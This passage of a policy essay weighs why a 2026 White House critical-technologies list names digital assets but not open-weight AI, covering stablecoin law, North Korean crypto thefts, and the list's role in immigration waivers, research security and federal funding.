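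A Chinese retreat from open-weight AI would help both sides of the American argument. The United States could hold back without leaving the field to China, and Amodei's hope that Beijing might join in testing, at least to prevent biological weapons, would seem more realistic. An essay in Lawfare had already argued in July that it was a fallacy to leave AI unregulated at home because China wouldn't regulate either. On the other hand, countries that had built on Chinese models would look for a new supplier, and American open-weight models could replace the Chinese ones.

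### Whether this was OSTP's reason

Someone at OSTP could have accepted much of this argument in August, and it would have been a respectable reason to leave "open-weight AI" off the list. AISI's findings on the shrinking cyber gap were a few weeks old, and an unconditional entry would have endorsed releases that some government officials were considering testing.

The OSTP director's public statements suggest the opposite. In an August 2025 post, Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models and contrasted its approach with earlier talk of a ban, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He could have changed his mind over the next year, during which Mythos arrived. But the testing exemption and Cairncross's speech, both in early August 2026, suggest that the administration as a whole hadn't changed course.

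The safety argument doesn't appear in the strategy either. The Next Web observed that the AI entries don't mention compute thresholds, a common way of singling out the most powerful models for special treatment. The pillar on protecting American technology would have been the natural place to warn about adversaries downloading American weights, but it contains no such warning.

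## Whether digital assets belong on the list

OSTP did not explain why it included digital assets or why it did not name open-weight AI. Any case for including digital assets therefore has to be inferred from other laws, orders and strategies, and OSTP may have had different reasons, or none in particular.

"Distributed ledger technologies and digital assets" could mean a way of keeping records secure, dollar-backed tokens that people use as money, or a market that thieves and hostile states exploit. These call for different policies. Under Appendix A, agencies are to maintain US leadership in the areas it lists, so it matters whether the country needs to lead in a technology or only to defend itself against people who misuse it. With ransomware, for example, the US needs only good defenses.

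### Ledgers as secure records

In an ordinary database, an administrator can change an old entry, and so can a hacker who steals the administrator's password. On a distributed ledger, an altered entry wouldn't match the copies that other organizations hold.

The usual security example is a supply chain. Suppose a chip maker records a part's serial number on a shared ledger when it ships the part, and each later holder adds an entry. An aircraft builder could then trace the part back to the factory, and a distributor who had bought it from an unknown source couldn't backdate the paperwork unnoticed. But the ledger protects an entry only after someone has made it. A dishonest supplier can still put a genuine serial number on a counterfeit chip, so buyers also need inspections or tags that are hard to copy.

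Congress had this use in mind in December 2022, when it told OSTP to write a research strategy for distributed ledgers. The same provision, *National research and development strategy for distributed ledger technology* in the U.S. Code, describes a project in which the federal standards institute looks for useful applications, including more trustworthy supply chains, and builds one example. Congress wanted OSTP to consider America's competitive position and other countries' efforts, and to weigh benefits against risks such as software flaws, fraud and illicit finance. It was asking how much ledgers mattered and had not concluded that they were critical.

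In the 2026 strategy, OSTP comes closest to discussing digital assets when it promises research on "digital tools for verifying component provenance". A ledger could be one of those tools, but so could a well-run database or a chip with a built-in identity.

In the best-known trial of the idea, Walmart and IBM put supply records for mangoes on a shared ledger in 2016. Walmart reported that tracing a package to its farm took 2.2 seconds instead of nearly seven days. Much of that gain probably came from getting everyone's records into one digital system, which doesn't require a ledger. Maersk and IBM later built TradeLens, a much larger system for shipping documents, but announced its closure in November 2022 after failing to get enough of the industry to cooperate.

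In the 2023 Economic Report of the President, President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers criticized blockchains in general as well as cryptocurrencies. It wrote that many prominent technologists had found distributed ledgers "either not particularly novel or useful", as quoted by Ledger Insights.

Other parts of the same White House disagreed. A strategy on technical standards, also from 2023, made ledgers a priority because they "increasingly affect a range of key economic sectors", according to Blockworks' *White House Tackles Digital Identity, Distributed Ledgers in New Tech Standards*. That reason is more economic than security-related. That same week, the economic advisers were promoting a 30% tax on the cost of electricity used for mining, the computing work that keeps Bitcoin's ledger running.

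The military has been interested in blockchains but slow to use them regularly. CoinDesk reported in 2020 that the armed forces were looking at blockchain ledgers for combat operations, but the work was at an early stage. In 2025, a National Defense University paper was still recommending that the Pentagon be required to run pilot projects using blockchains for logistics.

All this supports using ledgers where several organizations need to share records but don't trust one another. It is a weak argument that the United States must lead in them, because the main designs are public and the Pentagon could adopt a good one wherever it came from.

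Standards may be an exception. CoinDesk noted that China already had a state-approved network for running ledger-based services in 2020. If foreign ports and customs offices came to depend on a network like that, its operators might decide who could join and who could see the records. The US would then have a reason to want its own technology widely used, though it would first have to persuade ports and customs offices that they need a ledger.

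### Stablecoins and the dollar

The administration's reasons for supporting digital assets are mostly about money. Trump's order *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025), signed on 23 January, made the "responsible growth and use" of digital assets official policy. One stated aim was to protect the dollar's "sovereignty" by promoting dollar-backed stablecoins around the world.

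The order also banned federal agencies from creating a central bank digital currency, a digital dollar issued by the Federal Reserve. Trump said such a currency would endanger financial stability, privacy and national sovereignty. The administration thus wanted private companies to supply the world with digital dollars.

The order set up a working group on digital assets that included the president's national security adviser and his assistant for science and technology. Kratsios, OSTP's director, holds the second post. The head of the office that wrote the 2026 list therefore had a seat in the group that shaped policy on digital assets, and that alone may explain why the entry survived.

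The GENIUS Act of July 2025 turned part of this policy into law. Issuers of payment stablecoins must hold at least a dollar in reserve for every dollar of tokens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, short-term US government debt and a few similar assets. Issuers can't pay interest to token holders, so they can keep what the reserves earn.

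Suppose a shopkeeper in Nigeria buys $100 of stablecoins to protect her savings from inflation. The issuer can put her $100 into Treasury bills, which means lending it to the US government. If millions of people do the same, the government can borrow a little more cheaply, and more of the world's trade and savings will be in dollars. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* predicted a "surge in demand for US Treasuries."

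How much of the demand is new depends on where the money comes from. The shopkeeper's savings add demand if she would otherwise have kept them in naira, but an American who moves $100 out of a fund that already holds Treasury bills adds none.

The amounts were also small when the law passed. Stablecoins were worth roughly $250 billion in total, according to Blockworks' *President Trump signs GENIUS Act into law*. Even if issuers had put all of it into Treasury debt, they would have held less than 1% of the more than $36 trillion the federal government owed. A senior Treasury official still expected stablecoins to have "a profound effect" on demand for US debt as more people adopted them.

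The security argument is that the dollar's wide use gives the US power over other countries. Banks that handle dollars generally need access to the American financial system, so Washington can cut off a company or government by forbidding banks to deal with it. Stablecoins could weaken this power, because people can send them to each other without a bank, or extend it, if their issuers have to obey American orders.

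The GENIUS Act is meant to produce the second outcome. All issuers must be technically able to "seize, freeze, or burn" (permanently destroy) their tokens when the law requires it, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs GENIUS Act into Law* (2025). A court or an authorized federal agency can issue the order, under the definition in the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*. The Senate Banking Committee's fact sheet *The GENIUS Act Bolsters National Security* argued that the law would spread use of the dollar in a way that fits American sanctions and law enforcement.

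This is the best reason for wanting the US to lead. If most of the world's digital dollars came from a foreign issuer that ignored American courts, Washington would lose a tool it uses often. The act partly addresses this by barring exchanges and similar firms in the US from offering foreign stablecoins whose issuers don't comply with lawful orders. It can't do much about an exchange abroad that deals only with foreigners, so it helps if the most popular issuers are American.

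The lead the US needs, though, is in the supply of trusted dollar tokens, which depends much more on the currency, the reserves and the courts than on scientific research. OSTP's list is supposed to guide research and development, and better ledgers wouldn't do much for the dollar if people stopped trusting American debt.

The argument also doesn't apply to Bitcoin, which has no issuer that could be ordered to freeze it. Trump's January order nevertheless protects people's right to use public blockchains and to hold the secret keys to their digital assets themselves instead of leaving the keys with a company. The administration was promoting both tokens that the government can freeze and tokens that it can't.

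Trump makes a different argument for Bitcoin. He told CBS that he didn't want China to become "number one in the world in crypto", and he has said that Bitcoin mining should be concentrated in the US (Oramas, 2025, *Crypto Left Out of Trump's National Security Strategy*). Miners run the computers that add new payments to Bitcoin's ledger. A country that controlled most of them could, in principle, block certain payments or reverse recent ones. That would be a serious security problem only if something important depended on Bitcoin, and it isn't clear that the American economy or armed forces do.

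### What the National Security Strategy left out

OSTP wrote the 2026 strategy to support the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), but that document's text, apart from the president's opening letter, never mentions cryptocurrency, Bitcoin, blockchains or stablecoins. The technologies it names in its list of "core, vital national interests" are AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

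The strategy does have a passage on keeping America's lead in finance, which it describes as a source of leverage for national security. The passage says the country will use its "leadership in digital finance and innovation" to keep its markets the envy of the world. Elsewhere, the strategy mentions helping poorer countries tie their currencies more closely to the dollar. Stablecoins would fit both aims, and a drafter at OSTP could have had them in mind.

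But "digital finance" also covers card payments, banking apps and electronic trading. Oramas concluded that crypto's role in the security agenda was unclear, and the science strategy did little to clarify it. OSTP treated digital assets as a cybersecurity subject and wrote nothing about the dollar's international role.

### Theft, sanctions evasion and ransom

Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency address can send its coins anywhere, and usually no bank can cancel the transfer. Exchanges, where people buy and sell coins, often hold their customers' keys, so a thief who breaks into a single exchange can steal an enormous sum.

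The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the thieves quickly converted some of the money into Bitcoin and other assets and spread them over thousands of addresses, which makes the money harder to trace. The FBI expected the thieves to launder it further and eventually exchange it for ordinary currency.

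A theft from Binance after the strategy came out was more than four times as large. Lee (2026) reports in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* that North Korea-linked hackers took $6.36 billion, equal to 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product. Binance said it had replaced about 90% of the stolen amount. This helps its customers but doesn't take the money away from North Korea, and analysts told Lee that the proceeds could help pay for the country's military ambitions.

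TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. If those totals include the full amount stolen from Binance, that one break-in accounts for about half of the $12.8 billion. TRM sells crypto-tracing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the FBI's findings on Bybit leave little doubt that the problem is real.

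A company can evade sanctions by taking payment in tokens from a willing customer, without any bank checking either name. Cryptocurrency also lets ransom gangs collect from a victim in another country without opening an account there.

The public record of payments also helps the police. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the American East Coast, paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, to criminals who had locked its computers. Investigators followed the payment along Bitcoin's ledger and obtained the key to an address holding most of it. The Justice Department announced in June that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

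These crimes are the clearest link between digital assets and national security, because a hostile state with nuclear weapons gets billions of dollars from them. But they mainly create a need for secure exchanges, better tracing and quick freezing of stolen tokens. American leadership can help by bringing more issuers and exchanges within reach of US courts and by producing more companies that know how to trace payments. It wouldn't stop thieves from breaking into a badly protected exchange in another country, and wider use of digital assets would give them more to steal.

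If OSTP included digital assets because of the threat, the wording is odd. The appendix lists defensive work in other areas, such as "interference, jamming, and spoofing detection" for satellite navigation and "detection, tracking, characterization, and defense" for missiles. OSTP could have written "tracing and recovery of stolen digital assets", but it listed the assets themselves.

The administration's cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 may explain the inclusion of digital assets better than the crimes do. Its pillar on keeping American superiority in critical and emerging technologies includes a promise to support "the security of cryptocurrencies and blockchain technologies" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). The Defiant's *White House Cyber Strategy Puts Crypto Under Federal Umbrella* reported that no earlier presidential cybersecurity document had explicitly named blockchain as a technology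 to protect.

Five months before the list came out, the White House described crypto as a critical technology that needed protecting. That description is the closest thing to an official precedent for the 2026 wording. It also fits the listing of digital assets under cybersecurity, although the 2024 list had already put them in a similar area.

The cyber strategy offers only a thin reason for including digital assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), the strategy presented cryptocurrencies and blockchains, along with AI and quantum computing, as technologies paramount to American innovation. It did not explain what the United States would lose if another country led in them. An action plan that might have covered this was supposed to accompany the strategy but didn't appear with it.

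### The president's family and the industry's money

Critics of the administration's crypto policy offer another explanation, which is that the president's family is in the crypto business. There is a coin called Official Trump, and the president's son Eric leads a Bitcoin mining company, American Bitcoin Corp, as Oramas mentions. The family also has ties to World Liberty Financial, which launched a dollar stablecoin in 2025. The president signed a law that makes stablecoins more respectable, and that could benefit his family.

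AP's *Trump signs new stablecoin regulations into law* (2025) described the GENIUS Act as a milestone for the digital asset industry, which had "spent heavily to strengthen its legitimacy and political might". AP also reported that the act had passed both houses by wide bipartisan margins, so its support extended beyond the president's circle.

The act deals with conflicts of interest partly through disclosure. The president, the vice president, members of Congress and other federal employees must report stablecoin holdings above $5,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Disclosure lets the public see an official's interest in a decision but doesn't stop the official from making it. The requirement covers only stablecoins, so it wouldn't apply to an interest in a mining company.

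The conflict is a good reason to scrutinize the administration's financial rules for crypto, where a decision can be worth a lot of money to particular companies. It explains much less about the list. Distributed ledgers have been on every version since 2020, under presidents of both parties, and Biden's White House added digital assets in 2022, before the Trump family's crypto ventures began. OSTP also shortened the entry in 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if it were favoring the industry.

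A mention in an appendix probably isn't worth much to the family anyway. By Oramas's figures, the Official Trump coin had fallen about 90% from its peak by December 2025, and American Bitcoin's shares had lost 51% of their value, after almost a year of strong White House support. An executive order and a major law hadn't held those prices up, so one line in a list of 87 subfields was unlikely to do so.

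Private interests may still have had some effect. OSTP cut dozens of other subfields, and an official who doubted the value of ledgers might have hesitated to remove one of the president's favorite industries from the list. There is no public evidence of this, and Tucker's charge of favoritism toward well-connected companies, reported by The Next Web, was about AI firms, not crypto ones.

### Whether the comparison with open-weight AI is fair

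The headline compares digital assets, a family of technologies, with open-weight AI, a way of releasing a technology that is already on the list. AI and autonomy has 12 subfields, while ledgers and digital assets share one. If the space given to each technology reflects OSTP's priorities, OSTP cares far more about AI.

The list doesn't mention "public blockchains", which would be a closer match for "open-weight AI" because anyone can join them, unlike ledgers restricted to a group of companies. For both digital assets and AI, OSTP named the technology without specifying who controls it. "Digital assets" covers stablecoins that their issuers can freeze as well as bitcoin, which nobody can freeze. Similarly, "foundation models" covers closed models that their developers can withdraw as well as open-weight models that they can't.

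The government has been more specific about openness elsewhere. In the 2022 law on ledger research, Congress asked OSTP to include "public and permissionless" ledgers, which people can use without anyone's approval. Trump's January 2025 order goes further and defines blockchain as only technology with publicly available source code. A private ledger with secret code wouldn't qualify, but it could still come under "distributed ledger technologies", a wider term in both the order and the 2026 list.

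That order gives Tucker's side a better comparison than the list does. In it, the administration wrote openness into the definition of blockchain and promised to protect people's access to the technology. For AI, the Action Plan praises open models but leaves developers free to keep their weights closed. The difference is partly technical, because a public blockchain needs strangers to run its software and check one another's copies, while a language model answers questions equally well whether its weights are public or secret.

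It is fairer to compare the two by their importance to national security. Open-weight models already run in American products, help both defenders and attackers of computer networks, and give China a possible source of influence abroad. The security case for leading in ledgers is weaker, and the case for leading in stablecoins fits better in a financial strategy. On the evidence available in August 2026, someone writing a new list could reasonably have included open-weight AI before digital assets. But OSTP was revising an existing list, where keeping an entry takes less of a decision than adding one.

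## What a place on the list does for a technology

Officially, a place on the list did little for a technology in 2024, although Tucker's complaint and the crypto headline both imply that it matters. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that its list "should not be interpreted as a priority list" for policy or funding. Agencies "may consult" it, for example when planning research, competing for foreign talent or keeping sensitive technology from misuse.

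OSTP dropped that disclaimer in August 2026 and wrote an instruction instead. Agencies should give the listed areas a dedicated focus in their research, and in national security work they should prioritize putting those technologies to use. The White House attaches some practical benefits elsewhere in the strategy:

- Agencies should develop ways to fund research quickly in CET areas.
- The government should encourage universities and other partners to offer more scholarships and fellowships in "designated CETs".
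- In the early and middle stages of development, agencies should form partnerships with companies and give priority to the Appendix A areas.
- The more detailed plans that OSTP promised are for the listed technologies.

A listing therefore matters more than it did two years earlier. But nearly all of this is what agencies "should" do, with no deadline or penalty for ignoring it. The research instruction, rapid funding and partnerships apply to whole technology areas, so open-weight and closed AI projects qualify equally.

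OSTP's examples in these passages don't include information management and cybersecurity, the area that contains digital assets. For early partnerships, OSTP names AI, quantum, nuclear, biotechnology and space. For later stages, where it wants agencies to rely more on companies and act as customers, it names communications, sensing, manufacturing, computing and navigation.

### What the budget memorandum says

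The strategy has no budget. On funding, OSTP refers agencies to a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Kratsios signed it on 21 July with Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request. Agencies consider the memo when preparing their requests to OMB, and Congress then decides what to fund. The government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, so even small changes in priorities can redirect a lot of money.

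*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) discusses AI at length but doesn't mention open-weight models, digital assets, distributed ledgers or the CET list. The new list came out 27 days later, although OSTP was presumably working on both at once.

They mainly want to move money toward basic research, especially in the physical sciences and engineering. For AI, they want agencies to support the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. They also want to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and tell agencies to favor work that industry is unlikely to do by itself. A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to fund under those criteria, whether or not its developer published the weights.

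Kratsios and Vought do want agencies to fund scientific models. Such a model might learn from laboratory data how materials behave under intense radiation, then predict which alloy would last longest in a fusion reactor. They argue that no single group can assemble enough data and computing power to build these models, so the government should develop them as "shared, pre-competitive assets for the research community".

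That is the closest the memo comes to endorsing open models. Under the memo, an agency could share a scientific model by publishing its weights, or by keeping them on a government supercomputer and giving approved researchers accounts. Still, a university hoping to build an open scientific model would probably find this phrase more useful than a mention in Appendix A, because agencies have to consider the guidance containing it when they request funding.

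Researchers who work on ledgers have less to cite. They could point to cryptography, which is among the memo's priorities in mathematics and computer science, but those developing a new token would have to find support elsewhere.

The memo gave agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding 90 days, until 19 October, to submit plans for matters such as longer grants, faster reviews and better recruitment. Agencies were to put their choices of technology in their budget requests, so the deadline doesn't help any particular technology either.

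### Lists with the force of law

Appendix A imposes no legal obligations, whereas a company can break the law by ignoring the Commerce Control List, which sets out the civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology whose export may need a license.

The two lists also serve different purposes. An exporter of advanced chips compares a chip's performance with the figures in the relevant control, then checks the destination and the customer. An exporter couldn't use an entry such as "foundation models" this way, because it gives no threshold at which a model becomes sensitive. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two closed models, and it didn't need an entry on the CET list to do so.

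In a 2018 law, two years before the White House began the CET list, Congress asked for a separate list of "emerging and foundational technologies" for export control. Under that law, agencies identify technologies essential to national security, weigh how controls would affect American research, and let the public comment before Commerce imposes them. Officials may consult the CET list during this process, as the 2024 edition invited them to do when protecting sensitive technology. The CET list and the export controls often cover the same technologies. Quantum computing was on the CET list in February 2024, and Commerce placed new controls on quantum computers that September. But officials already considered quantum computing sensitive, so the overlap is poor evidence that the list caused the controls.

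Investment screening uses a similar term, "critical technologies", which has its own legal definition. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block them. Some foreign investors have to notify CFIUS in advance if the business deals in critical technologies. Congress defined these mostly by pointing to other legal lists: weapons, goods under certain export controls, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the emerging and foundational technologies from the 2018 law. OSTP's listing of digital assets doesn't bring an American blockchain company under this definition, but the company might fall under it for another reason, such as making encryption software that the export rules control.

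The White House list has had an advisory role in CFIUS reviews. In a September 2022 order, President Biden told OSTP to periodically publish a list of technology sectors fundamental to American leadership, and told CFIUS to consider it where appropriate. The order did not change which deals CFIUS could review.

The 2026 strategy doesn't mention that order. OSTP writes that CFIUS should consider American technology leadership when it assesses risk, and that the administration will consult Congress about expanding the committee's "critical technology jurisdiction". The plan to consult Congress suggests that adding a technology to Appendix A doesn't by itself expand that jurisdiction.

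Rules on American investment abroad are also separate. OSTP describes restrictions covering AI, quantum systems, semiconductors, supercomputers and hypersonics under a program that Congress wrote into law in 2025. All five are on the CET list, but digital assets aren't among the five.

### Immigration officers and the subfields

The clearest practical use of the list is in immigration. A foreign scientist who wants permanent residence through a job normally needs an employer, and the employer has to show the Labor Department that no qualified American is available. A national interest waiver removes both requirements. *National Interest Waivers for Advanced Degree Professionals or Persons of Exceptional Ability*, a notice of January 2022 guidance from the immigration agency USCIS, gives three tests for a waiver. The work must have merit and national importance, the applicant must be well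 placed to advance it, and waiving the requirements must benefit the country.

USCIS guidance on national interest waivers directs officers to the White House list when they decide whether a field is critical and emerging. Officers look at the subfields, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Updates Guidance Adjudicating Requests for ‘National Interest Waiver’* (2022), so this is the only documented use of the list in which a particular entry can matter. An engineer who builds open-weight language models can cite "foundation models", and one who designs ledgers can also cite an entry. A battery researcher could cite a battery subfield in 2024 but not in 2026.

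The Institute for Progress' *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process* explains that applicants whose technology is dropped from the list can still show national importance in other ways, for example through a letter from an interested agency or by working in an industry that invests heavily in research.

The guidance appears to have changed what people did, judging by figures in the same article. In fiscal year 2019, 9,260 petitions for people in science and engineering sought a waiver, out of 59,100 in the same green-card category. In 2023, the figures were 20,950 out of 53,960. Requests for waivers more than doubled while the total fell slightly, so many applicants seem to have switched to an easier route.

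It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the list itself. The same guidance clarified the tests in other ways, and from January 2023 applicants could pay for a decision within 45 business days instead of waiting 10 to 12 months. Two immigration lawyers who co-wrote the article filed a batch of short petitions for people with doctorates in critical and emerging fields, and officers approved every one. The article doesn't report a comparison group with doctorates in unlisted fields.

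The approval rate for waivers of all kinds later fell from about 96% in fiscal year 2022 to 55.2% in 2025, according to the National Law Review, which found that officers were giving less weight to "broad sector-wide claims" and more to measurable results in the United States. In quarterly figures compiled by the law firm Manifest Law, the rate dropped to 35.7% in mid-2025 and had recovered to 55.3% by the spring of 2026. The list was in place throughout, so working in a listed field evidently didn't protect applicants once officers became stricter.

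The guidance still appears to be in use. *USCIS Updates Guidance on EB-2 National Interest Waiver Petitions* describes a later revision that builds on the 2022 rules. Davidson, writing for Manifest Law, reported that the agency had withdrawn a plan to rewrite the regulations for these green cards. Another firm, WeGreened (2026), advertised in July the approval of a bioengineer with three journal papers and 13 citations, whose petition referred to "federally recognized critical and emerging technologies".

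There is slight doubt about whether the 2022 guidance covers the new list, because the guidance refers to lists from the National Science and Technology Council or the National Security Council, while OSTP calls Appendix A an update to its own list. Officers will probably treat Appendix A as the successor to the 2024 edition, but a lawyer with a client in batteries has a reason to argue that it isn't.

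### Research security, standards and allies

For a university, having its research on the list can mean more paperwork. In November 2024 the Department of Energy set up a process for checking whether projects it funds are exposed to foreign interference. If the department finds a warning sign, such as a researcher's ties to a foreign recruitment program, it considers whether the project is in a critical and emerging technology area, according to the University of Michigan's *DOE RTES Framework for Financial Assistance and Loan Activities Summary* (2024). It may then ask for extra reporting or, as a last resort, remove someone from the project. In *DOE Announces Research, Technology, and Economic Security (RTES) Framework*, the department promised "right-sized" requirements for early academic work. Because the department considers a project's technology area, a separate entry for open-weight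 AI wouldn't have changed the test. It isn't clear whether the department still applies the process in the same form in 2026.

Other agencies use different lists or none. The National Science Foundation's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) set out a review that would start with quantum research and then expand to the "key technology areas" in the CHIPS and Science Act. Congress wrote that list, which includes AI, batteries and, under data and cybersecurity, distributed ledgers. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* still describes the review as current, but uses the looser phrase "critical and emerging technologies" for what the agency may examine.

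The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), bases its reviews of basic research on foreign recruitment programs, foreign funding, patents, and links to organizations on its prohibited lists. None of the four depends on which technology the researcher is studying. Members of Congress have also used the CHIPS Act list. One Senate bill, S. 3957 (U.S. Congress), defines "key emerging technologies" as that list plus photonics and electronics.

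On standards, OSTP writes that the United States will work with like-minded partners on "CET norms, standards, and governance" and take a larger part in international standards bodies. It sets no priorities among subfields. The 2023 standards strategy did more for ledgers by listing them separately, but the 2026 strategy doesn't say whether the 2023 one still applies.

Agreements with allies are also organized by technology area. The administration is expanding cooperation in AI, nuclear energy, quantum, communications, navigation and space under what it calls technology prosperity deals. OSTP gives these areas as examples, so others may be possible, but digital assets are not among the examples. American and British researchers could propose a joint open-weight model as AI work, but they would still have to persuade both governments to fund it over other AI projects.

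### Three proposals for one repair depot

Suppose a federal research office wants to reduce the time government aircraft spend waiting for repairs, and it has money for one of three projects. A university proposes to train a language model that diagnoses faults from mechanics' notes and publish the weights. A company offers to develop a closed model for the same job and install it on the government's own servers. A group of parts suppliers wants to build a distributed ledger that tracks every part from factory to aircraft.

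The list covers all three projects. Both models come under "foundation models" in the AI area, and the ledger has its entry under information management and cybersecurity. The instruction to maintain American leadership applies equally to both areas. The engineers' immigration lawyers would have a subfield to cite in each case. OSTP doesn't rank the areas or subfields in the appendix, so the office can't use the list to choose among the projects.

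The budget memo from Kratsios and Vought is more useful, because it would lead the office to ask which of these projects would happen without federal money. If the company already sells something similar to airlines, its case is weak. The university may do better, since few companies would pay for a specialized model and then give it away. The ledger looks like later-stage development, and agencies that want to expand such work significantly have to explain why industry wouldn't do it alone.

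The office would then compare the options as any buyer would. If aircraft are grounded because parts are lost or counterfeit, the ledger might help, but a better diagnosis won't. If mechanics keep replacing the wrong component, one of the models is the better choice. The office would also compare price, accuracy, security and who will maintain the system in five years.

If OSTP had written "foundation models, including open-weight models", the university could have quoted that in its application, and an official who already preferred its project could have quoted it to a skeptical boss. But the company would have been no less eligible, and the office could still have chosen it. By leaving those words out, OSTP withheld a signal in favor of open models, but it didn't exclude them from any program.

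### Whether the signal is worth money

Someone who agrees with Tucker can answer that officials decide a good deal of government spending by signals. They usually have more acceptable proposals than money to fund them, and backing one that matches the wording of a White House document is safer. Applicants know this and borrow the wording. After a few years, a phrase from an appendix could have shifted a lot of money without making anyone ineligible. Open-weight models might need the help more than closed ones, whose developers have a sales team and a finished service to offer.

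There is some evidence that agencies and their suppliers take notice of the list. The previous year's research memo put American leadership in critical and emerging technologies first among its five priorities, according to the University of Washington's *Trump Administration Releases FY27 Research Priorities Document* (2025). Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) treated that memo as a forecast of what agencies would invest in. The National Science Foundation's *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* also adopts the goal of American leadership in these technologies. MeriTalk took the August strategy to mean that agencies should prioritize the 14 areas, and Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, published a guide to the White House strategy for its market.

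Most of this evidence is about whole areas of the list, or just the phrase "critical and emerging technologies". It supports the view that a field benefits from being on the list, as AI is. It gives little support to the narrower claim that open-weight AI loses money because it has no subfield of its own. The immigration figures come closest, but the agency had explicitly told its officers to consult the subfields. Federal buyers don't seem to have a similar instruction.

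The evidence that a place on the list matters is thinnest for procurement. One reason is that the Pentagon, the biggest customer for military technology, has its own list of six "Critical Technology Areas", which the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering uses to guide the department's priorities. Applied AI is one of them, and none is about ledgers or digital assets. A company hoping to sell an open-weight model to the army would do better to show how the model serves one of those six areas than to look for its technology in Appendix A.

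Distributed ledgers have been on every White House list since 2020. If a listing reliably led to purchases, the armed forces should have been using ledgers routinely by 2025, but that year's National Defense University paper still recommended pilot projects. Ledgers may have been less useful than their supporters hoped, but in that case usefulness mattered more than the listing. An official who wants to support open models would do better to quote the 2025 Action Plan, which endorses them by name.

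The 2026 changes will allow a better test because OSTP removed batteries and data centers from the list and added agent identification. Over the next few years, researchers could compare federal spending on these subjects with spending on subjects whose status didn't change. They would have to allow for other causes, since an administration that removes batteries from the list may also cut their funding for reasons other than the list. The first figures should come with the president's 2028 budget request, due in early February 2027.
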